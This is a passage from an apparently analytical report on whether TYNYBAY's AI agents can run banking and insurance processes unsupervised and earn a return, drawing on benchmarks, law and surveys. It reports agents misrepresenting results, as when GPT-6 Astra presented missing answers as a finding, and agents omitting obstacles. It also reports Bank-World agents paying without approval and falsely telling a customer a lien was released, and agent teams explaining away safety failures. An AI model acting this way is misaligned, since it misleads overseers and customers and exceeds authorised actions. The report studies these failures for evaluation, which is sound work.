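Gopu describes two clients without naming them. The first is a "major insurer" that wanted to modernise its claims processing. TYNYBAY found in the first week that extracting data from documents was the bottleneck, built an agent to do this over the next two weeks and deployed the agent in the fourth. Gopu reports 80% faster processing and savings of $2 million in eight weeks. A competitor had meanwhile spent nine months on a claims portal with an empathetic chatbot, which 15% of its intended users adopted.

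The savings are large for so short a time. If a claims clerk costs $40 an hour, $2 million pays for 50,000 hours, the full-time work of about 310 people for four weeks or 155 people for eight. A major insurer could have that many clerks, or the $2 million could be a forecast for a whole year. Gopu doesn't give the number of claims, the processing time before the agent, the price of the project or the error rate. The 80% could refer to the whole claim or only to reading the documents.

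For the second client, a bank, TYNYBAY automated the internal processing of loans in six weeks for $200,000. Gopu reports a 60% cut in processing time. He compares this with a chatbot that guided applicants through their loan applications, took eight months and $1.2 million to build, and had a completion rate of 20%. The automation was meant to speed up the bank's own work and the chatbot to help customers apply, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better. Gopu also doesn't say how long a loan took before, whether an employee still approved each one, or whether the faster decisions were sound.

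The price is hard to reconcile with TYNYBAY's Clutch listing. At $49 an hour, the top of the listed range, $200,000 buys about 4,080 hours. That is 17 people working full time for six weeks, a lot for a firm with 10 to 49 employees. The listed rates may not apply to agents, or the price may include software. The bank's $200,000 and 60% are also the MAP's cost and efficiency gain in Gopu's return comparison, so the comparison may be based on this one client.

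### How much is left to people

TYNYBAY tells banks that its agents run workflows "without human intervention" and "handle complex exceptions autonomously". It makes almost the same promise to insurers and healthcare companies. Yet its home page offers "Human-in-the-Loop" as a feature, and Himatsingka promises both that and autonomy in Gopu's press release. Elsewhere, TYNYBAY says that AI should "amplify human potential, not replace it".

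Part of the confusion is that "human-in-the-loop" can describe quite different designs. In one, a person approves every result before it takes effect, as in Dawson's rule that AI recommends and humans decide. In another, people see only the cases a program sends them, as in Gopu's sample code, where the agent decides on every invoice that passes the checks. The promise to handle complex exceptions autonomously gives the agent more autonomy than either design, and it contradicts Dawson's statement that unusual cases go to experts. TYNYBAY probably decides how to involve people separately for each client, since Gopu's advice for planning an agent includes the question "Where must humans intervene?"

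Other builders also differ on human review. Tang and colleagues analysed 6,003 publicly shared programs from n8n, a tool for connecting language models to other software. Only 2.78% had a human approval step before an outside action, such as sending an email. Many of these programs are probably examples and tutorials, so companies may be more careful with their own systems. The teams Pan and colleagues interviewed often had people check an agent's output before anyone relied on it, even when the agent served outside customers.

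By Gopu's own numbers, the client could have people approve every invoice and still save time. If the agent handled 9,500 invoices a month and a reviewer spent 45 seconds on each, as at Tesisquare, checking them all would take 119 of the 2,375 hours saved. That estimate may be too low, because an invoice that takes 15 minutes by hand probably takes longer to review. If review took the same share of the manual time as at Tesisquare, it would need about 890 hours, and the client would still save nearly 1,500. The harder problem would be keeping reviewers attentive when almost every invoice they see is correct.

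## Can such agents run a business process without a person?

An agent that works alone has to get every step in a sequence right, and small error rates add up. If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the whole sequence succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. The client in Gopu's example has 10,000 invoices a month and an error rate of 5%, or 500 faulty invoices. The table shows how an agent would do on the same invoices if each took ten steps, such as reading the total, finding the purchase order and scheduling the payment.

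| Accuracy of each step | Invoices fully correct | Faulty invoices out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 100 |
| 99.5% | 95.1% | 489 |
| 99% | 90.4% | 956 |
| 95% | 59.9% | 4,013 |

The agent needs about 99.5% accuracy at every step to match the client's 5% error rate. TYNYBAY's advertised 99.9% would be well above that, even if it applies only to a single step. At 99% per step, the agent makes nearly twice as many mistakes as the client already has. Over twenty steps, 99% accuracy results in 1,821 faulty invoices.

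### What checks and reviewers change

The formula describes an agent that nobody checks. Suppose the client adds automatic checks to the 99% agent, and they catch 80% of its 956 faulty invoices. About 765 then go to a person and 191 go through unnoticed. If the reviewers correct 90% of the faulty invoices they see, they miss another 76, so about 268 remain, roughly half of the original 500. But the checks will also flag some correct invoices. If they flag 5% of those, people still have to review about 1,200 invoices a month, or one in eight.

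When Gosmar and Zenezini gave the language model in Tesisquare's invoice system the PDF files directly, it got every required field right in 60% of documents. Adding software that sorted the documents, split the files and turned each page into orderly text raised this to 90%. Automatic checks and human reviewers added much less. Most of the improvement came from ordinary engineering around the model, which is mildly encouraging for a firm of former cloud engineers.

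Gosmar and Zenezini also report a "full-pipeline automation rate" of 97% for 955 documents in live use. This is the share that didn't fall back on older software or manual entry. It can include documents that a reviewer corrected, so the share that the system handled alone may be lower. A buyer should ask any supplier, TYNYBAY included, whether its automation figure includes documents that a person corrected.

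### Mistakes come in clusters

The formula also assumes that mistakes are independent, which real ones aren't. *InsClaimBench* (2026), which tests how well models settle insurance claims, shows how wrong that assumption can be. The test uses 3,780 invented but realistic claims for car, property and health insurance. Each claim involves about 23 rules on average, such as whether the policy excludes a particular expense. The models judged every rule, and in separate steps decided whether the insurer should pay and how much.

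GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that came before the GPT-6 series, judged 95.48% of the rules correctly but got every rule right in only 36.90% of claims. The formula happens to match this result, giving about 36% after allowing for the different number of rules in each type of insurance. Its estimate is far too low for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a cheaper Chinese model. That model judged 87.13% of rules correctly, which should give a perfect score on about 6% of claims, but it got a perfect score on 26.51% because its mistakes were concentrated in some of the claims.

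Each model also failed repeatedly on particular rules. GPT-5.6 Sol was wrong about one property rule, on excluded expenses, in 44% of cases, and DeepSeek's model was wrong about another in 77%. Running the agent twice and comparing the answers would catch few of these mistakes, because the second run would tend to repeat them. But recurring mistakes are easy to find in shadow mode, and the insurer could then give that one rule to a person and let the agent judge the rest.

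In 48.20% of claims, GPT-5.6 Sol misjudged at least one rule but still reached the right decision on whether to pay. The insurer may have trouble explaining such a decision, and the same misjudgement could lead to the wrong decision on a later claim.

*InsClaimBench* is one of the few such tests with a human comparison. Four claims experts worked through about a tenth of the material. They matched the reference answer on 93.99% of individual rules, slightly fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol. They also matched it on 96.79% of decisions to pay and 96.32% of amounts, while the best of the six models reached only 80.19% on decisions. The best model score for getting both the decision and the amount right was 73.15%. A model can therefore do better than experts on individual rules and still be much worse at settling a claim. The claims were tidier than real ones, which probably raised the models' scores,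 but the test left out the strongest models of late 2026.

### Tests on office and banking work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested newer models on its own employees' work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its staff. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 met 82% of the requirements on average, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the most important findings.

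An earlier round in October used the same approach. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each model got 11 tasks, including designing graphics and writing short research articles. It had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee, and it got one attempt with no human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a failure that shows a risk of leaving an agent unsupervised. GPT-6 Astra had to run an experiment on other models and set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models.

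Epoch's tasks are more open-ended than processing an invoice, so a failing score there is weak evidence of whether an agent can copy figures from a form. Hong and colleagues found that the models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. A bank also needs to know whether a model would succeed again the next day, which can't be measured with one attempt per task.

*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four models on 50 tasks, with eight attempts per model at each task. The tasks were set in two simulated banks and included loan payoffs, refunds and payments to suppliers. In half of them, the agent worked from a single assignment, while in the other half it dealt with a simulated bank manager who supplied information, approved payments and sometimes changed the instructions. For a full pass, the agent had to get everything right, including the payments, records and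 messages.

| Model | Single assignment: attempts passed | Tasks passed all eight times | With a manager: attempts passed | Tasks passed all eight times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55.0% | 8 of 25 | 42.5% | 5 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.0% | 6 of 25 | 44.0% | 2 of 25 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38.5% | 0 of 25 | 36.5% | 1 of 25 |
| Grok 4.7 | 34.0% | 1 of 25 | 36.5% | 0 of 25 |

GPT-6.1 Sol passed all eight attempts on 32% of single assignments. If its successes had been random, that figure would have been less than 1%, so it could do some jobs dependably and usually failed others. Grok 4.7 was more erratic, passing 22 of the 25 tasks with a manager at least once but none of them every time. A client who saw only a good demonstration couldn't tell whether the agent would succeed at that job consistently or only sometimes.

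The agents made ordinary, expensive mistakes. In one task, they had to credit a merchant for two returns and collect the processing fees, but in 27 of 32 attempts they deducted the fees from the credit and then charged them again. In another, they paid out the correct total of $40,000 but divided it wrongly among three partners in 15 of 32 attempts, errors that a check on the total would have missed. On nine tasks where payments needed approval, agents paid without it, or paid an amount that nobody had approved, in 41 of the 255 attempts that included a payment.

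Across the single assignments, the models reached an acceptable main decision in 574 attempts but left required actions undone in 173 of them. Unfinished work is of little use to a client. *AutomationBench* (2026), a test of agents that work across several business apps, gives no partial credit, on the grounds that businesses don't want half-finished workflows.

Rupawalla concludes that "Agents should not yet be used unsupervised for financial workflows." That seems right for work of this difficulty. But the tasks weren't a random sample of what a bank does. Language models also helped write the tasks, played the manager and marked much of the work. There is no score on the same tasks for bank employees, some of whom would surely forget to update a record too.

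Other tests suggest that agents do worse in conditions like those inside a real client. In *WorkWorlds* (2026), agents met 76.7% of the marking criteria when experts had prepared the materials for each task, but 68.0% when they had to work with everything an employee in that job could see. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes a customer-service test in which the agent must find the bank's policies while dealing with a simulated customer. The best models of early 2026 solved about 25% of cases on one try, and about 40% when they were given the right documents. Newer models would probably do better, but a good search tool wouldn't have prevented most of these failures.

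Nobody appears to have tested TYNYBAY's own agents in this way. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests that a bank could ask the supplier to run the same cases several times and report separate figures for success, consistency, rule-breaking and recovery from errors, because a single accuracy figure wouldn't show all four. The supplier would set minimum scores before the test.

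### What companies do with agents in practice

Companies that already use agents seem to keep people involved. Pan and colleagues found that most runs were ten steps or fewer, which limits how far errors can build up. Of the deployed agents in their survey, 92.5% served people rather than other software. In 74% of cases, the builders relied mainly on people to judge the agent's work. Interviewed teams often started with their own employees as users, where mistakes did less harm and someone was there to notice them. The builders named reliability as their biggest problem.

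Even so, 83% of the builders who had compared an agent with other software or with people doing the work preferred the agent. Those builders had an agent in use or on trial, though, so the sample would miss most of the companies that tried one and gave up. Pan and colleagues collected the data between April and November 2025, when models were weaker. They are now auditing deployed systems directly, which should provide better evidence than builders' accounts of their own work.

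A client could also replace a clerk with a conventional script. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (2026) compared a script with an agent on one healthcare process, in which the software logged in, looked up patients and downloaded their test results. Both completed every step, but the script took 16 seconds per patient and the agent took 207, at about six times the cost per report. In a repeat test a week later, the script's accuracy had changed by 0.44 percentage points and the agent's by 3.51. A script can break when someone redesigns the web page, while an agent may cope with the change. But for a stable process with fixed steps, a client that wants to remove people altogether might do better with a script.

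### Whether a network of simple agents can do complex work

TYNYBAY plans to grow by adding agents, each with a narrow job, until together they run a whole process. Dividing the work this way makes each agent easier to build and test, but it also creates a risk that no agent is responsible for the overall result.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Either a single agent wrote the whole program, or a project-manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and a business goal of keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The data made it impossible to meet both goals, so the agents had to choose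 between them.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but about 1 and 5 points with two less capable models. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A more capable model therefore doesn't guarantee a safer team, and a team that does well on one task may do badly on another.

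The main cause on the sepsis task was diffusion of responsibility. An agent with one module to write was less likely to test the finished program on real data. If it noticed that the program missed sick patients, it was more likely to explain the problem away or treat it as another agent's job. In a statistical analysis of all the models in the study, the single agent scored 24 points higher on safety than the team. The difference fell to 4 points once Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. Diffusion of responsibility explained the news recommender results less well.

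Some obvious remedies, including a group chat and having the agents review each other's work, didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole program's safety, with permission to change any part of it, and to have the project manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work.

Teams of agents can still be good at complex work. Earlier research that Srinivasan and colleagues build on found teams more effective than single agents, but also less aligned with their developers' intentions. A team that missed sepsis cases did keep costs down, as instructed. The study's findings may not apply directly to invoice processing, where agents would normally follow a fixed sequence and wouldn't face two incompatible goals. All the models in the study also came from Anthropic. But a similar problem could affect a client of TYNYBAY. An extraction agent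 could read an invoice correctly, a validation agent could confirm that the sums agree, and a payment agent could pay it on time. If the supplier had already sent the same invoice under another number, the client would pay twice even though each agent had done its job. A person or another agent needs to be assigned to check whether the payment should be made at all.

### Agents that don't mention a problem

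A system that relies on the agent to call for help works only if the agent recognizes and reports its problems. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two of the company's tests, the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI has made these omissions much rarer in Codex, its coding agent, by adding instructions. A services firm that builds on the same models would have to write and test its own instructions.

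*Bank-World* contains a similar failure. After a customer repaid a truck loan, the agent had to ask another department to release the bank's claim on the vehicle. In one attempt, the agent had only sent the request but told the customer that the bank had released the claim. Across the four models, 10 of 32 attempts failed the requirement to report the title's status truthfully. The remedy is to check the bank's records instead of the agent's account. In the invoice example, ordinary code could confirm each night that every invoice the agent reported as paid appears in the bank statement, and that the statement shows no other payments.

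### Legal limits on credit decisions

A bank in the European Union may need to involve a person in lending decisions even if a loan agent like TYNYBAY's is accurate. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if the law specifically allows it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. If the lender relies on a contract or consent, the applicant can insist that a person step in and can contest the result.

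Calling the agent's output a recommendation doesn't necessarily avoid the rule. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score, as the German credit agency SCHUFA does, can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. TYNYBAY's credit analysis agent only advises, and Dawson's principle is that humans decide. But if bank employees nearly always accepted the advice, a court could treat the agent's output the same way. The employees reviewing it need the time, information and authority to disagree.

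The EU's AI Act also regulates the software itself. It treats systems that assess a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. The supplier must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it, override its output and stop it. These duties don't require a person to approve every loan. They were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. Lending systems usually stay in use for years, so even with a delay, a bank buying one now would be unwise to choose a design without human oversight.

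The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, adds a rule for consumer loans. If a lender assesses a borrower's creditworthiness automatically, the borrower can ask for human intervention, including an explanation and a review of the decision.

These rules protect individuals, so a loan to a company would mostly fall outside them. TYNYBAY's credit analysis agent reads financial statements, which suggests it is meant at least partly for business lending. The AI Act's fraud exception might also cover the agent that checks documents.

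India, the two firms' home market, has looser rules. Its 2023 data protection law has no equivalent of Article 22. In August 2025 the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the banking regulator, published a committee's report on AI in finance. The report recommended that AI support human decisions and defer to human judgement, but it didn't ban automated lending. The RBI's 2025 digital lending rules keep lenders responsible for what their outside service providers do, so a bank couldn't shift the blame for a bad credit decision to RVAI. A cautious Indian bank would probably want a person involved even where no rule requires one.

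### Faster models and narrower jobs

An optimist could argue that most of this evidence will soon be out of date. Epoch's leading score was 65% in October and 82% in November. If the two rounds are comparable, the share of unmet requirements fell by about half in a month. Epoch also dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on a test of using a computer and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Prices are falling too. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) cites OpenAI figures in which GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional workflows at less than a third of the cost.

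Progress is real but uneven, and a client shouldn't rule out an agent because an older model failed. OpenAI's best model scored 65% in both of Epoch's rounds. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early users of GPT-6.2 saw it get stuck in unproductive loops and declare tasks finished too soon, although OpenAI believes some of them had missed last-minute improvements. Results also vary widely between models. In a test of 18 models on simulated nine-hour workdays, Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days, while 13 of the others completed less than 20%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). TYNYBAY doesn't disclose which models it uses. Even the top score is far below the 99.5% per step that the invoice example requires, and the last few errors may be the hardest to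 remove. Hong and colleagues warn that the models may have been passing the easier requirements first.

The other reply is that TYNYBAY starts with one repetitive process, so it doesn't need an agent that can do everything. Agents are most dependable on repetitive work. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) measured this on ServiceNow, software that companies use to handle internal requests. The researchers gave agents ten versions of each type of task, with different records and values. An agent's estimated chance of getting all ten right was 55% for filling in a form from clear instructions, 69.4% for ordering items from a catalogue, and zero for reading or calculating a value on the screen. The models date from early 2026 or before, so the exact figures have probably improved, but the difference between the two kinds of work is very large.

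Much of what TYNYBAY sells involves reading values from invoices, loss records and loan applications. Agents can struggle with this even when the business software supports them directly. *FORCE-Bench* (2026) tested one such agent, built for Microsoft's Dynamics 365 finance system, and measured an accuracy of 0.77 on questions about balances, invoices and payments.

The answer depends on the product. Insurance renewal reminders can run without a person, because a program only has to compare two dates and send a message. This hardly needs a language model. An agent that extracts loss records could handle most documents alone if the insurer checks the doubtful ones and a random sample of the rest. The collections agent is harder to leave unattended, because it negotiates with people who may be in financial difficulty, and a bad promise or threat is hard to take back. The loan agent is the least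 suited to running alone, because its mistakes may take years to appear and rejected applicants in Europe can often demand that a person review the decision.

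## Do companies that buy AI agents earn a return?

An agent that does its job well can still lose money for the company that bought it. The return is the value of the labour it saves, minus the cost of building it, paying for the language model, checking its work, correcting its mistakes and keeping it running. Gopu's accounts of two clients include only one of these costs, the $200,000 price of the bank's agent.

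In an invented example, an insurer receives 5,000 claim forms a month, and a clerk who costs $20 an hour spends 12 minutes copying each form into the claims system. An agent takes over the copying, and a reviewer on the same pay spends six minutes checking each form.

| Monthly item | Amount |
|---|---|
| 1,000 clerk hours saved | +$20,000 |
| Building the agent ($60,000 over two years) | −$2,500 |
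| Model usage, at 30 cents a form | −$1,500 |
| Checking every form | −$10,000 |
| Correcting mistakes that still get through | −$2,000 |
| Upkeep | −$3,000 |
| **Net gain** | **$1,000** |

Without checking, the insurer would gain $11,000 a month, but the reviewers use up most of that. With every form checked, the insurer needs about 17 months to recover the $60,000. If reviewers check only one form in five, the net gain rises to $9,000 a month and the insurer recovers its money in about five months, as long as mistakes on the 4,000 unchecked forms cost less than the $8,000 saved on checking, or $2 a form. If a missed mistake costs $100 on average and reviewers catch every mistake on the forms they check, checking pays for itself only when the agent gets more than 2% of forms wrong.

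The return also depends on wages. If the clerks cost $5 an hour, which is plausible in India, doing the work by hand would cost the insurer only $5,000 a month, and the agent would lose money even if nobody checked its work. Indian engineers might charge less to build and maintain the agent, but the insurer would probably pay about the same for the language model.

### Production, time and profit

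Whether an AI project reached production, whether it saved time, and whether it changed profit are separate questions, though people who discuss the return on AI often confuse them. An agent can be in production and save no time because employees redo its work. It can also save time without raising profit. The insurer in the example gets its $20,000 only if it pays for fewer hours, perhaps by cutting overtime or ending a contract with an outside firm, or if the clerks do other work worth as much. If the clerks are just less busy, the insurer pays the same wages plus the cost of the agent.

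Sivaram's "measurable business value" would have to mean a profit for the client. A bank's total profit is too broad a measure for one agent, because a change in interest rates would hide the agent's effect. Comparing the cost of the process before and after the agent is introduced is a fairer test, as long as the client counts everything it spends on the agent.

### The claim that 95% of companies get nothing

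The best-known figure on AI returns does not separate the three questions. *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), said that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Between January and June 2025, the team reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people from 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences.

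The 95% figure seems to come from a chart about AI tools made for a particular task, in which 60% of organisations had looked into such a tool, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had implemented one successfully. The 95% counted as failures therefore include the 40% that never looked into a tool and another 40% that looked but didn't try one. One in four of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded.

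It is also unclear what the 5% achieved. Challapally and colleagues describe them in one place as having reached production, and in another as "extracting millions in value". In a note to the chart, they count a tool as successful if users or executives said it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity, profit or both. A company could be in the 95% because it never deployed the tool, the tool saved no time, or nobody had noticed a change in profit.

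Challapally and colleagues measured returns six months after the pilot, and concede that this may be too short for complex systems. The hypothetical insurer that checks every form would have looked like a failure at six months but would eventually have made its money back.

Critics were harsher. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) quotes Kevin Werbach, a Wharton School professor, who wanted NANDA to release its full data or retract the report. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, called the sample tiny and noted that the press had made it sound larger by citing 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees. In the newsletter AI Realist, msukhareva argues that the report's framing serves NANDA's agenda. NANDA develops a way for agents to work together, and the report lists NANDA among the systems that will determine which suppliers succeed. Investors took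 the report as a judgment on AI as a whole, which Fortune (2025) considered a misreading, and sold shares.

The interviews are more useful than the percentage, which is of little use. Companies succeeded quickly with narrow, simple jobs, such as sorting spending into categories, and failed when they tried to automate all of purchasing. That supports TYNYBAY's habit of starting with one process, but its promised 4 to 8 weeks looks optimistic. The best mid-sized companies took about 90 days to go from a pilot to full use, and large ones took nine months or more.

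Some of the largest savings came from back-office work. Companies saved $2 million to $10 million a year by ending outsourcing contracts for customer service and document processing, and financial firms saved $1 million a year on outsourced risk checks. A cancelled contract is better evidence of increased profit than hours saved, because the company stops paying the bill. But the companies are anonymous, so outsiders can't check these savings, just as they can't check Gopu's.

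### Outside partners and in-house teams

The same report contains the best statistical argument for hiring a firm like RVAI. According to Challapally and colleagues, about 67% of projects with outside partners reached deployment, compared with about 33% of projects that companies built themselves. They caution that companies reported their own results, and that companies that choose a partner may differ in other ways, such as being better at buying technology.

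More seriously, the two percentages don't fit the chart. If a quarter of pilots succeeded overall, the two groups can't have succeeded 67% and 33% of the time, because the overall rate would have to lie between those figures. Challapally and colleagues may have used a different definition of success here. Or the percentages may not be success rates at all, because a table in the report labels almost the same numbers as shares of deployments, with 66% coming from partnerships and 33% from in-house teams. The researchers also admit that they lacked precise data on how many projects companies had started, which they would need to calculate a success rate.

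Partnerships may still have done better than in-house projects. Companies started far more projects in-house, so if two-thirds of the successes really came from partnerships, their success rate was more than double that of in-house projects. But the comparison is between partners that offered customised tools that learn from feedback and in-house projects of every kind. A new firm also might not do as well as an established partner. Many of the purchasing managers ignored most start-ups' pitches, and some preferred to wait until a supplier they already used added AI.

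Building in-house has become easier since then. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 32% of respondents' organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with AI coding agents. The figure was 36% at financial institutions and 19% at insurers, though only 40 people from insurers answered. Van der Veken adds that many executives used to think they needed the right outside partner to move quickly, and now ask what it would take to build the tools themselves. The survey figures cover only decisions not to buy, and the software that companies built instead may have turned out badly. Even so, a comparison from early 2025 is a weak guide to what a bank should do now.

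### Gartner's forecast and "agent washing"

In June 2025, the research firm Gartner forecast that companies would cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or poor control of risks. Its announcement doesn't explain how it arrived at 40%. Gartner cites a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, in which 19% said their organisation had invested significantly in agentic AI and 42% said it had invested cautiously. These answers are about spending, so they can't support a forecast of cancellations. Cancelling isn't always a bad sign, since a company that drops a poor project early saves money.

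Gartner also accused many suppliers of "agent washing", which means selling chatbots, assistants or older automation as agents. It estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of suppliers sold real agents, but it didn't name them or give a test for identifying them. TYNYBAY could face this accusation, since Gopu's sample invoice program follows fixed steps. The label matters less to the client's return than the price, because Gartner recommends ordinary automation for routine work and agents for work that requires decisions. A supplier harms the client when it charges extra for calling a fixed program an agent.

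The forecast has a year left to run, and the evidence so far is mixed. *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data* (Hale, 2026) describes a report in which more than half of firms had abandoned AI projects over unclear goals. This is consistent with one of Gartner's reasons, but it doesn't test Gartner's number, because a firm that dropped one project out of twenty counts the same as a firm that dropped them all. Meanwhile, Tinkoff and colleagues found that 40% of respondents from companies with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling up agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller companies, the share stayed at 22%. Companies can cancel many projects and still use more agents than before if they start enough new projects.

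In *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons*, Lazzaro (2026) looked at Adobe, Salesforce, the IT services company Kyndryl and the mining company Freeport-McMoRan. These companies learned to deploy fewer agents for more specific jobs, measure results strictly, and let business teams redesign their work from scratch. TYNYBAY's method fits the advice about specific jobs, but its offer to design agents around a client's existing way of working conflicts with the advice about redesign.

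### What executives report

Executives and employees are much more likely to say that AI makes them more productive than that it raises profit. Tinkoff and colleagues surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Of those who used AI in their jobs, 80% said it had made them more productive. But 37% of all respondents said AI had added anything to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes, about the same share as in 2025. Only 6% attributed at least 5% of those earnings to AI and also called its value significant.

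Nearly three-quarters of that 6% had fundamentally redesigned some of their workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. This doesn't prove that redesign caused the gains. Well-run companies may be better at both redesigning work and making a profit, and McKinsey sells advice on this kind of redesign.

Savings in particular departments were common but small. Among respondents whose companies used AI in service operations, 38% reported lower costs there, but only 7% reported a cut of 20% or more. TYNYBAY advertises a 40% cut. A single well-chosen process can have a larger percentage cut than a whole department, but 40% would still be unusually good, and a client should not base its budget on it.

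Running costs reduce the return. One in five respondents, and 24% of those at financial institutions, said such costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. Suppliers charge for language models by the token, a short piece of text. The price per token has fallen, but companies' use has grown faster. FM magazine's *Businesses foresee productivity gains as AI adoption accelerates* links to an October 2026 article in which many finance leaders reported AI costs above budget. Large companies may also wait years to recover their investment. PYMNTS's *The Enterprise AI Payback Curve* gives a payback period of five to six years, whereas Gopu claims that an insurer saved $2 million in eight weeks.

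A larger and more representative survey found even less effect on company results. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 companies in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Of these executives, 89% reported that AI had had no effect on their company's sales per employee over the previous three years, and the average gain was 0.29%. Only 69% of the companies used AI, so at most about one in six of the users reported an effect. The executives expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years.

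These panels are unusually good, because central banks helped run most of them and verified who was answering. The executives' sales and employment forecasts have also been fairly accurate. But their answers are still opinions, and the question covered every kind of AI, including text generators an employee might open once a week.

Executives may overrate AI. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) asked 734 US finance executives about the effects of AI on revenue, employment and output per worker. From the answers on revenue and employment, they calculated a productivity gain of about 0.6% in 2025, but the executives' direct estimates of the gain in output per worker were higher. Baslandze and colleagues think the figures differ because revenue is slow to catch up and doesn't yet reflect better quality, though the executives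 may also have been too optimistic.

80,000 Hours doubts that employees can become more productive while profits stay flat, since a competent company should then be able to sell more or hire fewer people. That is a good argument about the long run, but in the short run a company may have nothing more to sell, or may be unwilling to dismiss anyone until it trusts the new system. Some of the gap may have been closing by November 2026. *The progress is real* (Hale, 2026) covers a report by the consulting firm Deloitte in which some companies were finally seeing a return, although they still had little idea which uses of AI were responsible.

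The finance executives' budgets also suggest that a client takes a large risk with a custom agent. The median company with 500 or more employees planned to spend $300,000 on AI in 2026, and the median smaller company planned to spend $12,500. The $200,000 that Gopu's bank paid would use up two-thirds of the larger budget on one process.

### What economists have measured

Company accounts are better evidence than executives' impressions, but studies of them conflict. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) matches European companies with similar American ones to isolate the effect of AI, and finds that adopting it raised labour productivity by 4% in the short run without reducing employment. The gains were concentrated in medium and large companies, and were greater where companies also invested in software, data or training. This supports RVAI's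 idea of selling advice and training with the agent, but is less encouraging about its chances with small clients.

By contrast, *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found no significant link between AI adoption and revenue per employee among large American companies. Only 5.7% of these companies had adopted AI deeply by 2025, up from 1% in 2022, so a real effect could easily be too small to detect. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that American firms that used AI more broadly also performed better. But Yotzov and colleagues found that larger and more productive firms were already more likely to use AI, so success may lead to AI use as much as AI use leads to success.

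Researchers with direct access to usage records can't tell whether companies earn a return either. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) examined companies' use of ChatGPT and warned that rapid adoption doesn't necessarily mean an immediate change in productivity, because the records have yet to be linked to the companies' output.

These studies also cover AI in general, so they are only indirect evidence about agents. And revenue per employee can miss the savings from a back-office agent. If an insurer ends a contract with an outside document processor, its costs fall and its profit rises, but its revenue per employee doesn't change because its revenue and its own headcount stay the same.

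This may help explain why studies disagree about where the returns come from. Challapally and colleagues found some of the best savings in back-office work. Baslandze and colleagues, who used revenue per employee, found that gains came mainly from better products and reaching more customers, with no reliable link to operational efficiency. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, also cites earlier studies in which companies that used technology such as AI for innovation earned more than those that used it to cut costs. Most of TYNYBAY's agents are meant to cut costs or speed up existing work. They can still pay for themselves, but they probably won't increase a client's revenue.

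### Two banks

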